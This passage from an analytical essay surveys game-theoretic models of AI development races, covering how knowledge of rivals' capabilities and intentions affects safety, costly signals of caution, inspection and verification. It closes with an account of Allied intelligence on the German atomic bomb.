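In the worked example, the two players are always equally far along, and both know it. In a real race, a player may not know how far along its rival is, or even its own distance from the finish. Learning this can make a race safer or more dangerous, as learning about intentions can, but here the effect depends most on whether the race turns out to be close.

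### Capability minus safety

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, set out a model that several later ones build on. It has four steps.

1. Each team receives a capability at random, with every value between 0 and µ equally likely.
2. Each team chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
3. The team with the highest score, which is its capability minus its safety level, builds the AI first.
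4. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e is the team's enmity towards its rivals. When e is 0, the team does not mind who wins, and when e is 1, it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The range µ determines how much capability matters compared with cutting corners. Giving up all safety adds 1 to a team's score, enough to close 89% of the possible gaps between two teams when µ is 1.5, but only 19% when µ is 10.

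Suppose there are two teams, e is 1 and µ is 1.5. If no team knows any capability, even its own, both choose the same safety level s and each has an even chance of winning. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and each extra win is worth es to it. But it also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the half of races it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when es/µ equals 1/2, so s is 0.75 and the probability of disaster is 0.25. Armstrong and colleagues argue that a team might not know its own capability because AI developers know what resources they have, but not how hard the problem is or which approach will solve it.

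Now suppose each team knows its own capability but not its rival's. A strong team will probably win anyway, so it has less reason to cut corners than a weak one. In equilibrium, each team's safety level is half its capability. The strongest possible team, at 1.5, chooses 0.75, the level every team chose when capabilities were unknown, and all others choose less. The more capable team always wins. Its capability averages 1, so its safety level averages 0.5, and the average probability of disaster is also 0.5.

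If both teams know both capabilities, the weaker team is willing to drop all its precautions to get ahead. The stronger team therefore cuts its safety until it is only just in front, so its safety level equals its lead in capability. With a lead of 0.2, it causes a disaster 80% of the time, while a lead of 1 or more lets it be completely safe and still win. Averaged over all possible leads, the probability of disaster is about 0.52.

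The table gives the general formulas for n teams. No safety level can exceed 1.

| What teams know | Winner's safety level | Disaster probability in the example |
|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | µ/(en) | 0.25 |
| Only their own | own capability/(en − e + 1) | 0.50 |
| Everyone's | lead over the second team/e | 0.52 |

Armstrong and colleagues conclude that the more teams know about capabilities, the greater the danger. But in this example, nearly all the added danger comes from teams learning their own capabilities, which is not intelligence about a rival. Learning each other's adds only 0.02. With other values, learning a rival's capabilities can matter more, or even reduce the danger.

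| Range µ | Enmity e | No capabilities known | Only own known | Everyone's known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.19 |

Halving the enmity makes public capabilities slightly safer than private ones, because a leader then needs a lead of only 0.5 to be completely safe. Widening the range of capabilities has the opposite effect. When capabilities are private, only weak teams take big risks, and a weak team wins only if its rival is weak too, which becomes very unlikely as the range grows. When capabilities are public, a strong team also takes big risks if its rival is close behind. Close races also become rarer, but much more slowly than races between two weak teams.

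Adding teams usually increases the danger. With five teams, a range of 1.5 and enmity of 1, the probability of disaster is 0.70 if no team knows any team's capability, including its own, and 0.75 in the other two cases.

### Adding luck

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the team with the highest score always wins, however small its lead. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023), the outcome also depends on luck. A state that leads by d wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−md)), where m is the decisiveness of the race. When m is 0, each state has an even chance of winning. With a lead of 0.1, a state wins 65% of the time when m is 6 and 99% of the time when m is 50.

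Luck matters most when two states know that they are equally capable. A state that cuts its safety by ε raises its chance of winning by only mε/4. The same balancing as before gives a safety level of 2/(me), capped at 1. With enmity at 0.9, equal states take no risks when m is below about 2.2. Their safety level is 0.37 when m is 6, 0.04 when m is 50, and zero in a race without luck.

Luck therefore makes a close race, the most dangerous situation when capabilities are public, much safer. It reduces the danger less when states know only their own capabilities. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, the typical gap between winner and loser is then so large that a little more luck barely changes either side's chances, so weak states keep cutting corners on safety.

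Public information is therefore riskier than private information only in highly decisive races. In the case Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with a range of 1.44 and enmity of 0.9, private information is riskier when decisiveness is below 6, and public information is riskier above that. The difference almost disappears again in a race with no luck, where Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give a disaster probability of about 0.495 for both public and private information. Having no information is never riskier than having private information, whatever the decisiveness.

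Decisiveness is hard to measure and may change during a race. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect it to be low while nobody knows which research will work and high once the remaining steps are clear, as happened with the atomic bomb. If so, revealing capabilities could make an AI race safer in its early years and more dangerous near the end. Beliefs about decisiveness also matter. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that a state that thinks luck will decide the race might still cut corners because it believes its rival thinks otherwise.

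They also drop the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster, since a lagging state might run dangerous tests too. If both states' precautions count equally towards overall safety, each state gets less of the benefit of its own care and so takes less care. In the example with no information, a range of 1.5 and enmity of 1, the safety level would fall from 0.75 to 0.375.

In their model, what states know is given, so states cannot choose to spy or to disclose anything. No state knows more than its rival about both sides' capabilities. In a plain-language summary, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager warn readers not to rely too heavily on any one model, including their own.

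### The cliff at the finish

The 2018 forum post *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible* had already questioned the assumption that a tiny lead decides everything. Under that assumption, a player just behind its rival can go from certain defeat to certain victory by giving up a little safety, which the post describes as a cliff in the payoffs. This trade is worth making at almost any level of danger, so players keep undercutting each other on safety.

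Without the cliff, a player has to compare two modest changes. The post's rule is to move resources from safety to speed only if

(relative fall in the chance of a safe result)/(relative rise in the chance of winning) < relative loss if the rival wins

Suppose a player could raise its chance of winning from 50% to 51%, a relative rise of 2%, by lowering its chance of a safe result from 80% to 79.2%, a relative fall of 1%. The ratio of the fall to the rise is one half. The trade is worthwhile only if the player expects a rival's victory to be less than about half as good as its own. If the rival is much more careful than the player, losing may be better than winning, and the player should spend more on safety.

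One commenter argued that such cliffs mostly do not exist in reality, because nobody can be sure who will win and the runner-up may still gain a lot. The commenter concluded that a little more information about rivals is probably not a problem. Emery-Xu and colleagues' results partly support this, since luck can make public capabilities safer than private ones. But in their model, a state learning its own capability never makes the race safer, with or without a cliff.

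Roussel and colleagues also find that certainty about the technology encourages racing. In their model, each country either pauses or races, and a winner that raced has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI. They measure technological uncertainty by σ, which works like the inverse of decisiveness, so σ = 0.1 corresponds to m = 10. Let C be the harm from losing control, as a multiple of the value of a safe win. By their formulas, a mutual pause between two equal countries in a winner-takes-all race is stable if C is at least 1.6 when σ is 0.1, or at least 0.8 when σ is 0.2.

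Roussel and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that uncertainty about who is ahead also makes a pause easier to sustain. Under their formulas, this holds in at least one case, where C is 2, σ is 0.1 and one country leads by 0.2. When neither country knows which of them leads, each does better to pause if the other does. Once they find out, the leader still pauses, but the laggard races and wins 38% of the time. If the lead were 0.5, the laggard would still race but would win only 3% of the time.

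In Roussel and colleagues' model, the most dangerous thing for countries to discover is a moderate gap in capabilities, whereas in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model it is a near tie. One reason for the difference is that Roussel and colleagues allow disaster to be worse than defeat, which gives equally capable countries a strong reason to keep a pause going. Another is that countries in their model can't reduce safety a little at a time. A government deciding whether to reveal its capabilities would need to know which model fits its race better.

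### When players can respond

In all of these models, players choose once. If they can instead change speed during the race, each can also use intelligence about capabilities to tell whether the other is holding back.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh study firms that keep new models internal for a fixed time before deploying them, so a rival sees each model only after this delay. Suppose both firms are pacing, which means advancing no faster than safety research does. A firm that secretly starts to race can build up a lead before its rival notices. The rival then races too, but it never catches up. A longer delay makes this lead larger and cheating more tempting.

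At middling levels of danger, pacing is therefore an equilibrium only if the lag is short enough. Regardless of the lag, firms race when the danger is low and can sustain pacing when it is high.

One example uses one set of the paper's values for profits, discounting and the speed of safety research, and assumes a constant rate of disaster whenever the leading firm is ahead of safety research. Pacing then fails at any lag if that rate is below 0.5 and can survive any lag if it is 1 or more. Between those values, the longest lag pacing can survive rises with the rate, from 0.09 units of time at 0.6 to 0.61 at 0.9.

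Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could shorten the lag by letting an outside evaluator, such as the nonprofit METR, track their internal progress. This is the opposite of Armstrong and colleagues' advice to restrict knowledge of capabilities when enmity is high. Openness helps here because a firm that sees its rival racing can respond, and the rival expects that response.

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2026) considers how monitoring affects a country that fears its rival will finish first, using a model in which two countries decide when to deploy AGI. Suppose that deployment costs 8, that an AGI is safe with probability 80%, and that an unsafe AGI does 100 in damage to each country, whichever deployed it. The first to deploy gets a prize worth 20 if its AGI is safe. A country that deploys first then expects 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 100 − 8, or −12. If it lets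 its rival go first, it expects −20, because the rival's AGI is just as likely to be unsafe. It therefore deploys first, even though it expects a loss.

Tan calls the range of prizes for which this happens the suicide region. In this example, it runs from 10 to 35. If the loss from a disaster were twice as large, the region would extend to 60. The loss is the same for the country that goes first and the one that goes second, so it gives neither a reason to wait. The RAND game has the same feature when a country's rival is certain to accelerate.

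This reasoning assumes that the rival will deploy if the country does not. Tan argues that reliable monitoring can remove the fear of that happening. If the leader can see that its rival won't be able to deploy for a long time, waiting has a payoff of 0 for now, which is better than −12, so the leader can put safety first. Near the finish, monitoring could have the opposite effect. A laggard that sees its rival about to deploy might rush out an unsafe system to avoid losing everything.

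Tan makes this argument in words, and the equations do not include monitoring. As a remedy for the final sprint, Tan proposes guaranteeing the loser a share of the prize. By Tan's formula, a 42% share would be enough in this example to stop either country from deploying before the prize justified the risk to both.

### Why the results do not carry over to intentions

These models mostly assume that rivals know each other's motives. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, every team dislikes a disaster equally, has the same enmity towards the others and knows that the others feel the same. So a team can be surprised by how strong its rival is, but not by how reckless it is. Emery-Xu and colleagues let states differ in how much they fear a disaster. They expect democracies to fear it more than autocracies do, and find that a democracy chooses less safety against an autocracy than against another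 democracy. But they do not compare states that know each other's fears with states that have to guess.

Armstrong and colleagues' finding that ignorance is safest therefore has little bearing on intelligence about intentions, which helps when distrust drives the race and does harm when trust is holding it back. The effect of intelligence about capabilities depends instead on the size of the gap, how decisive the race is, and whether players can still respond to what they learn.

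The two kinds of intelligence also differ in whether both players learn the same fact. Players with accurate intelligence about the capability gap between them agree on who is ahead. But a type is a fact about only one player, so two governments can each learn the other's type without knowing that the other has done the same.

### When a reckless rival is far behind

A government that has both kinds of intelligence has to combine them. To see how, suppose one player in the worked example is now ahead and would win 90% of the time if both chose the same pace. A player who accelerates alone still multiplies their odds of winning by 7/3, which raises the chance from 50% to 70% when the players are level. As before, a disaster lowers a cautious type's payoff by 4 and a racing type's by 1, and the prize is worth 10 more than second place.

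If a cautious player knew its rival was racing and the two were level, it would accelerate, and an unsafe win would be certain. With this lead, it still wins 79% of the time if it holds back, so its expected payoff is 10 × 0.79 − 4 × 0.21, or about 7.1. Accelerating would give it 10 × 0.9 − 4, or 5. It therefore holds back, and the probability of an unsafe win falls to 21%. In general, a cautious player holds back against a racing rival if doing so still gives it at least a 50% chance of winning.

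The laggard's position is much worse. Accelerating against a restrained leader raises its chance of winning from 10% to 21%. That gain is worth 1.06 to it, while the added danger lowers a cautious type's payoff by only 0.82. So a cautious laggard accelerates too, and would hold back only if it put its loss from a disaster above about 5.1. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a similar tendency in a simplified race, although the finding comes from exploratory analysis.

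A player may therefore behave recklessly only because it is behind. An analyst who saw the laggard accelerate could not tell whether it was a racing type or a cautious one, and might wrongly expect it to keep racing after it caught up.

The table gives the unsafe-win probability when one player has this lead but neither knows the other's type.

| What the players believe about the gap | 40% of players cautious | 60% of players cautious |
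|---|---|---|
| Both wrongly think they are level | 1 | 0.44 |
| Both know that one is far ahead, but not which | 0.64 | 0.44 |
| Both know who is ahead | 0.68 | 0.52 |

When 40% of players are cautious, correcting the mistaken belief that the race is close makes it much safer. But players do best if they know only that the gap is large. Cautious players then hold back whatever they expect of their rival, since speed is unlikely to change who wins. Also telling players who leads makes the race slightly more dangerous, because cautious laggards speed up. This fits Armstrong and colleagues' result that players are safest when they do not know their own position.

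Once both players know who is ahead, learning each other's types changes nothing in this example, because the laggard accelerates whichever type it is and the leader can work that out. A government that discovered a gap this large would not need to find out what its rival intended. But if the laggard might put the cost of a disaster at 6, its type would matter again, because such a laggard would hold back if it expected the leader to do the same.

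The forum post on incentive gradients gives a similar rule for a player that cares only about safety, not about who wins. Such a player should speed up against a reckless rival only if its present chance of winning is below one quarter. This rule is a commenter's correction to the original post, which the author accepted. The threshold does not depend on how reckless the rival is, and it is lower than the one half in the worked example because this player does not want the prize for itself.

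Believing that a rival is careless can be dangerous if the rival is also close to finishing, because it gives a player an extra reason to go first. Tan calls this the saviour premium. It equals the cost of a disaster multiplied by how much safer a player thinks its own system is than its rival's. In the earlier example, suppose each country thinks its own AGI is 80% likely to be safe and its rival's only 70%. The premium is 100 × 0.1, or 10, which is more than the cost of deployment. Each country would then rather deploy first even if the prize were worth nothing. They cannot both be right about whose system is safer, but each would act on its own belief. Evidence that the rival was years from finishing would make the premium irrelevant for now.

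Neither kind of intelligence can fully replace the other. In the numerical example from *Racing to Ruin*, by Fudenberg and Koh, a firm that puts the chance of its rival being rational below about 5% will not stop first, even if the rival would see it stop immediately. If the rival would take more than 15 units of time on average to learn that the firm had stopped, the firm will not stop first even if it is certain that the rival is rational.

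## Can a cautious rival prove that it is cautious?

In an earlier example, two cautious countries both accelerated because China doubted American intentions. The United States had no convincing way to reassure China, since a government that was racing would also claim to be cautious.

### The security dilemma

Political scientists have studied a similar problem, called the security dilemma, since the early 1950s. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, explained that many of the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less safe. Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but that navy could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their trade. A fast AI programme is just as ambiguous, because a government may want it only to avoid falling behind.

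Jervis thought fear of exploitation drives the dilemma more than anything else. A state that could survive a rival's cheating can wait to see what the rival does. After the Napoleonic Wars, the sea protected Britain, so it could take a relaxed view of trouble on the Continent. Austria had strong neighbours on all sides and felt it had to act early. For the same reason, a player with a long lead in an AI race can show restraint first at less risk.

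### How a rare type can make everyone arm

Baliga and Sjöström show how far suspicion can spread between two countries that are each deciding whether to build new weapons. In their model, each country knows its own cost of arming, which may be moral or political as well as financial, but not the other's. Suppose, for example, that each country's cost is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 10. Arming while the other stays unarmed brings an advantage worth 0.1, and staying unarmed while the other arms brings a loss of 12.

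Only the 1% of countries whose cost of arming is below 0.1 would arm regardless of what their rival does. The rest would prefer that nobody armed, but would arm if they were sure their rival would. If the rival arms with probability p, a country does better to arm when its cost is below 0.1(1 − p) + 12p.

1. The committed 1% arm.
2. Every country therefore faces at least a 1% chance that its rival will arm. That is enough to make any country with a cost below about 0.22 arm too, which brings the total to 2.2%.
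3. A 2.2% chance is enough for countries with costs up to 0.36, so the total rises to 3.6%.
4. The total keeps growing, to 25% at the tenth step and 100% at the eighteenth.

Both countries therefore arm for certain, although each was 99% sure that the other did not want to.

The chain continues until every country arms if, for every level of cost, the share of countries with a lower cost is at least that cost divided by the loss. The even spread meets this condition. At a cost of 5, for example, the share is 50% and the ratio is 5/12, or 42%. If the uncommitted 99% all had costs between 5 and 10, the chain would not start, because a 1% chance of facing an armed rival would not persuade any of them to arm. An analyst who knows that committed types are rare therefore can't rule out an arms race without also knowing how many countries are nearly committed.

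The chain also requires each country to be unsure of the other's type. If it became common knowledge that one country's cost was above 0.22, there would be an equilibrium in which that country stayed unarmed and its rival did too, unless the rival was one of the committed 1%. A single convincing disclosure could therefore stop this arms race, even if the other country kept its own type secret.

### When talk restores restraint

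Baliga and Sjöström find an equilibrium in which each country announces that it is either a "dove" or a "hawk" before deciding whether to arm, and different types announce different things. This may seem surprising, because every country wants its rival to stay unarmed, whatever it plans to do itself, so every type would use peaceful words if they made that more likely. With the numbers above, Baliga and Sjöström's equations give three groups.

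| Cost of arming | Share of countries | Announcement | What the country then does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below about 1.5 | 15% | Dove | Always arms |
| About 1.5 to 2 | 5% | Hawk | Arms unless both said "hawk" |
| Above about 2 | 80% | Dove | Arms only if the rival said "hawk" |

The toughest countries, which are committed to arming, claim to be doves so that they can arm alone against a trusting rival. The middle group cares most about matching its rival's choice. These countries call themselves hawks, which gives up some chances of peace but lets them learn exactly what the rival will do. If both countries call themselves hawks, they can safely stay unarmed, because a country committed to arming would have claimed to be a dove.

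Without talk, both countries always arm. With talk, both refrain from arming 63% of the time, only one arms 24% of the time, and both arm 12% of the time. If only one country in 10,000 were committed to arming, both would refrain 95% of the time with talk. Baliga and Sjöström prove more generally that talk can make restraint almost certain if countries committed to arming are rare enough.

Even here, a peaceful country that hears the word "dove" can be only 84% sure that the speaker will not arm. Racing types are not rare in the AI race examples, where they make up 40% or more of players. Those examples also have no middle group, so both types would say whatever made the rival hold back.

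### When the doubt is about the danger itself

Acharya and Ramsay (2013), in *The Calculus of the Security Dilemma*, are less hopeful that talk can help. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, each country is unsure of the other's private costs. In Acharya and Ramsay's, the countries are unsure about a situation they share, such as whether military technology favours the attacker. They do not know whether they are in a prisoner's dilemma or a coordination game, and each has its own slightly inaccurate evidence. Two governments that ran separate secret tests of how dangerous AI is would be in a similar position.

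Suppose the danger can be measured as a number, and mutual restraint makes sense only if that number is above zero. One country measures it exactly, while the other's measurement may be off by up to 1 in either direction. Each country holds back only if it is at least 75% sure that the other will.

1. A country with a reading below −1 is certain that the danger is too low, so it races.
2. To be 75% sure that its rival's reading is above −1, a country needs a reading of at least −0.5. Below that, it races.
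3. Its rival reasons in the same way, so a country must be 75% sure that the rival's reading is above −0.5. For that, it needs a reading of at least 0.
4. Each further step raises the requirement by 0.5, without limit.

No reading is high enough to prevent a race. Two countries with readings near 10 would both be certain that the danger justified restraint and that the other knew it, but they would still race. As with the chain of hotline messages, they would race because of what each thinks about the other's beliefs. If each country needed to be only 40% sure of its rival, the requirement would fall at each step instead of rising, and restraint would remain possible.

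Acharya and Ramsay find that talk often cannot fix this. In two of their examples, talk changes nothing when only one country can speak and it must choose from a finite list of messages. If both countries can send one of two messages, talk still fails when each country's belief threshold is above 87.5% and each prefers that its rival show restraint, whatever it does itself. They have not shown that richer conversations would also fail, and they do not think their results contradict Baliga and Sjöström's.

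If racing types are rare, talking may therefore reduce doubts about how much a rival cares about an AI disaster. To reduce doubts about how dangerous the technology is, governments need evidence that both can see, such as joint tests with published results.

### Reassurance through small risks

Actions can be more convincing than words if a racing type would lose more from them than a cautious one would. Kydd (2000) argues in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* that trustworthy players can reassure each other if they will take bigger risks for cooperation than untrustworthy players will.

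*Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020) explains Kydd's theory with a two-round game. If both players cooperate, a benign player gets 2 and a hostile one gets 1. If only one cooperates, it gets −1, and the rival that exploits it gets 1 if benign or 2 if hostile. If neither cooperates, both get 0. If the game were played only once, a benign player would cooperate only if it were at least 50% sure that its rival was benign too.

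Suppose each player is only 20% sure that its rival is benign. The players can still build trust by starting with a round with smaller stakes. The table gives each type's expected total over both rounds, assuming that only benign rivals cooperate in the first round and that everyone takes that cooperation as proof of good intentions.

| First-round stakes, as a share of the second | Benign: cooperate first | Benign: refuse | Hostile: cooperate first | Hostile: refuse |
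|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.32 | 0.04 | 0.28 | 0.08 |
| 50% | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 100% | 0 | 0.20 | −0.20 | 0.40 |

When the first-round stakes are 20%, a hostile player also cooperates, because it gives up little and can exploit a trusting rival later. At 100%, even a benign player finds cooperation too risky. At 50%, only benign players cooperate, so cooperating proves that a player is benign.

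With these payoffs, if the initial level of trust t is below one half, the first round separates the types when its stakes are between 2t and 2t/(1 − 2t) times those of the second. This range always exists, which supports Kydd's claim that benign players can reassure each other however little they trust each other at first. But it narrows sharply as trust falls, from 80–400% when trust is 40% to 20–25% when trust is 10%. A government would struggle to judge the stakes that precisely.

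When Yoder and Haynes tested the game in a laboratory, moderate stakes worked best, as Kydd predicted. But cooperation was less common than the theory implied, and low initial trust made it harder.

An AI developer could follow the same approach by delaying one release, watching whether its rival did likewise, and only then slowing its main research. A delay of a few days would prove little, because even a racing developer could wait that long without losing much ground. A year might be too risky even for a cautious developer. If the race is nearly over, there may not be time for a trial round.

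### Four ways to pay for trust

A player can also choose what form a costly signal takes. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) compares four forms in a setting where the United States is about to build an AI that could overpower any rival. A rival that feared this might attack first. Restraint here means that the United States would not use its advantage to threaten another country's survival. A country could show restraint in this sense while racing as fast as it could and without spending more on safety.

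Their game has four steps.

1. Nature makes the United States either restrained or aggressive. Only the United States knows which, but both sides know the odds.
2. The United States chooses how large a signal to send.
3. The rival sees the signal and either attacks or waits. An attack is costly to both sides and ends the game.
4. If the rival waits, the United States gains its advantage and either exploits it or holds back. Exploiting it benefits only an aggressive government. For the rival, it would be worse than war.

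The four signals differ in when the United States has to pay.

| Signal | Example | Rival attacks | US exploits its advantage | US holds back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | Money already spent | Pays | Pays | Pays |
| Installment cost | Upkeep due later, unless war comes first | Does not pay | Pays | Pays |
| Tying hands | A public promise that is embarrassing to break | Does not pay | Pays | Does not pay |
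| Reducible cost | A deposit returned for good behaviour | Pays | Pays | Does not pay |

Sunk and installment costs never reveal whether the American government is restrained or aggressive. Suppose the United States would lose 5 from war, and an aggressive government would gain 10 from exploiting its advantage. A restrained government would accept costs of up to 5 to avoid war. An aggressive one would accept up to 15, because it would also gain the chance to exploit its advantage, so it can match any cost a restrained government would accept.

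Tying hands and reducible costs can persuade the rival to wait, though usually without revealing whether the American government is cautious or aggressive. If the penalty for exploiting the advantage is at least 10, even an aggressive government will hold back. Both types then send the signal, so the rival learns nothing about American intentions, but it waits because neither type would exploit the advantage.

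These two signals can reveal a government's type only if an aggressive government finds leaving its advantage unused at least as bad as fighting at once, perhaps because it fears that the rival will catch up. In this example, the penalty must also be at least 15. When both conditions hold, the aggressive government refuses to send the signal, and the rival attacks it.

It is hard to find a penalty that a country would still fear once it could dominate the world. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and other countries might no longer be able to. A deposit that seems huge today might be trivial to a country that AI had made far richer. Patell and Guest suggest keeping AI chips in a foreign country, where American developers could use them remotely but the host could seize or destroy them. An aggressive United States might try to take the chips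 back by force, but it would then have to strike both the host and its main target at once.

The United States could also change after sending the signal. Jervis made the same point about leaders, who cannot bind their successors. In Patell and Guest's model, a rival that has identified a government as restrained will still attack if the chance that the government turns aggressive exceeds the rival's loss from war divided by its loss from exploitation. If the rival would lose 5 from war and 50 from exploitation, the limit is 10%. Patell and Guest also apply this limit when both restrained and aggressive governments send the signal. But under their payoffs, a large enough penalty restrains a government even if it turns aggressive, as long as the gain from exploitation does not grow.

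Weaker signals may be enough in practice. Patell and Guest point out that a rival may doubt that AI could ever bring such an advantage, or that the United States would want to exploit it. A modest reassurance might then keep the rival from attacking.

### Paying for trust in a race over safety

In the worked example of an AI race, sunk costs can reveal a player's type. Suppose everyone knows that China is cautious (c = 4), but China does not know whether the United States is. China holds back if it is convinced that the United States is cautious, and accelerates otherwise.

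Convincing China that it is cautious raises a cautious United States' payoff from −4 to 0, a gain of 4. A racing United States that fools China raises its payoff from −1 to 1.3, a gain of only 2.3. A signal that lowers the sender's payoff by between 2.3 and 4 is therefore worth sending only for a cautious government. Patell and Guest get the opposite result because, in their game, an aggressive government gains more from the rival's trust than a restrained one does. Here the cautious government gains more because it is more afraid of a race. The signal must still lower the sender's payoff by at least 2.3, which is almost a quarter of the difference between winning the race and coming second.

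A deposit that the United States loses if it accelerates would be cheaper. A racing United States gains 1.3 by accelerating against a restrained China, so a deposit above 1.3 would deter it, and it would get the deposit back. But inspectors would have to detect the acceleration, and if they caught only half of all violations, the deposit would have to exceed 2.6.

### When silence is informative

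Some evidence of caution is convincing because others can check it. Suppose auditors score every developer's precautions from 1 to 5, with each score equally likely, and each developer can publish its score or keep it secret. If nobody published, rivals would assume an average score of 3. Developers with a 4 or a 5 would therefore publish. Rivals would then assume that a silent developer had a 1, 2 or 3, with an average of 2, so developers with a 3 would publish too. Those with a 2 would follow for the same reason, and only those with a 1 would have nothing to gain from publishing. Economists call this process unravelling.

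Unravelling makes silence as revealing as a published score, but only if everyone knows that the silent developer could have published without much harm to itself. A cautious government might stay silent because its evidence contains military secrets. Suppose 60% of players are cautious, and half of those can safely prove it. A silent player then has only a 43% chance of being cautious (0.3/0.7), so a cautious rival with c at 4 accelerates against it. If nobody could prove anything, the chance would stay at 60% and the rival would hold back. Players that cannot prove their caution are therefore worse off when others can, unless at least two thirds of cautious players cannot.

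When unravelling is complete, everyone's type becomes common knowledge. In the worked example, this makes the race safer if 40% of players are cautious but more dangerous if 60% are.

### What could a racing developer imitate?

According to Fudenberg and Koh, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed Amodei's September 2026 call for slower development. Critics warned that government intervention could mainly protect established companies.

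A racing developer could make the same call, because it would give up almost nothing until its rivals agreed to slow down as well. A developer in the lead might also hope that a joint slowdown would preserve its position. The call is therefore weak evidence of caution. Support for a specific law that would impose heavy penalties on the developer itself would be harder to imitate, because a racing developer would expect to have to pay the penalties or slow down.

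A developer gives up more when it admits outside evaluators. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to its own employees'. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

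A racing developer could imitate much of this too. It could admit evaluators but agree on a scope that left out its most worrying work, or redact the most damaging findings. It would find it harder to give evaluators wide access and let them publish without its approval, because they might reveal that it had skipped safety tests. Admitting evaluators therefore reveals more about a developer when they have more freedom. But evaluators mainly observe what the developer does, and even a perfect record of its tests would not show whether it would slow down if its rivals did.

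Anthropic also withdrew an earlier promise when it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February 2026. *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (The Next Web, November 2026) reports that the statement's organisers criticised this decision. In the worked example, only a player with c above about 6.7 holds back when it is sure that its rival will race. A promise to pause whatever rivals do is in effect a claim to be such a player.

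Dropping the promise weakens that claim but does not show that Anthropic is a racing type. A player with c at 4, 5 or 6 would prefer a joint pause to a race, but it would not pause alone against a racing rival either. A racing developer could also have made the original promise, intending to drop it as soon as it became inconvenient. So neither the promise nor its withdrawal shows whether a developer would slow down if others did. The public criticism suggests that breaking such a promise damages a company's reputation, but a developer that expected to win the race might accept the damage.

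### Inspection that reveals too much

Inspection could expose false promises, but it is also risky. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that inspections thorough enough to show that a country is keeping a deal may also reveal enough to help its enemies attack it. A deal is possible only if some level of inspection reveals enough to reassure the other side but too little for it to exploit.

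The worked example shows how this can prevent a deal between two racing types. Each gets −1 if both race and 0 if both hold back, so a deal is worth 1 to each. Cheating on the deal gains a country a further 1.3. If each country puts down a deposit of 3, which it forfeits when caught cheating, inspectors need at least a 43% chance of detecting acceleration to deter cheating. But suppose inspection also exposes secrets to thieves and saboteurs, which harms each country by 5 times the chance of detection. Above a 20% chance, that harm exceeds the value of the deal, so no deal is possible. With a deposit of 10, a 13% chance would be enough to deter cheating, and a deal could work. A larger penalty can therefore make up for less intrusive inspection.

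Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about verifying a ban on superintelligence. They expect that a superintelligence project would be separate from the rest of the economy and easy to distinguish from civilian AI, and they say that verification has worked in the past under those conditions. Those conditions seem less likely to hold if the developers are companies that use the same chips and data centres for research and for commercial products. Inspectors would then have to examine much of a country's AI industry to confirm that it contained no forbidden project.

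Patell and Guest describe how demanding verification could be. To trust a promise about what American AI systems can or will do, a rival would have to check the systems it knew about and make sure there were no others. That might mean tracking large amounts of computing power across the United States. Developers would also want to hide how their systems work, so that inspectors could not help rivals build their own.

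Inspectors could reduce this risk by measuring only how much computing power a developer uses, without seeing its methods. But they would not learn whether the developer was using that power to make its systems more capable or to test their safety. Embedded evaluators can see more, which is why developers want the right to redact their reports. A rival reading a redacted report cannot tell whether the redaction protects a trade secret or hides a skipped safety test.

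## What do past races and experiments show?

Countries have raced to build dangerous weapons before, and they were often wrong about what their rivals were doing. Archives, defectors and captured scientists have since revealed much of the truth, so historians can compare it with what each side believed at the time. Experiments and war games have much lower stakes, but they can test whether people choose as the models assume.

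### The German atomic bomb

The United States began the Manhattan Project, its programme to build an atomic bomb, largely because it feared that Germany would get one first. In June 1942, the physicist Arthur Compton warned that Germany could be dropping atomic bombs in 1943 if its scientists knew what the Americans knew. Compton had no intelligence about German work. He assumed that German scientists were as able as his colleagues and that their government also wanted a bomb.

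Compton was about right on Germany's capabilities, since the two sides were roughly level at that point, but he was wrong on its intentions. In 1942, just as the United States moved from research to production, Germany decided that a bomb would take too much effort. According to the Nuclear Museum's *The Race for the Bomb*, German scientists continued their research but never turned it into a large industrial programme.

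The Allies took years to be sure of this.

- In the summer of 1943, British atomic scientists learned that Germany would not get a bomb. The Federation of American Scientists (1994) reports that the Americans did not accept what the British told them.
- By the end of 1943, British intelligence had reached the same conclusion. It could easily follow the movements of Werner Heisenberg, Germany's leading physicist, and saw no sign of the factories a bomb would need.
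- In January 1944, General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, agreed that a German bomb was unlikely. He would not treat this as final while Germany might have enough uranium and its scientists had once shown an interest.
- In November 1944, the Alsos mission, a team of intelligence officers and scientists who followed the Allied armies across Europe, concluded from captured documents and laboratories that Germany had no bomb and would not have one soon.
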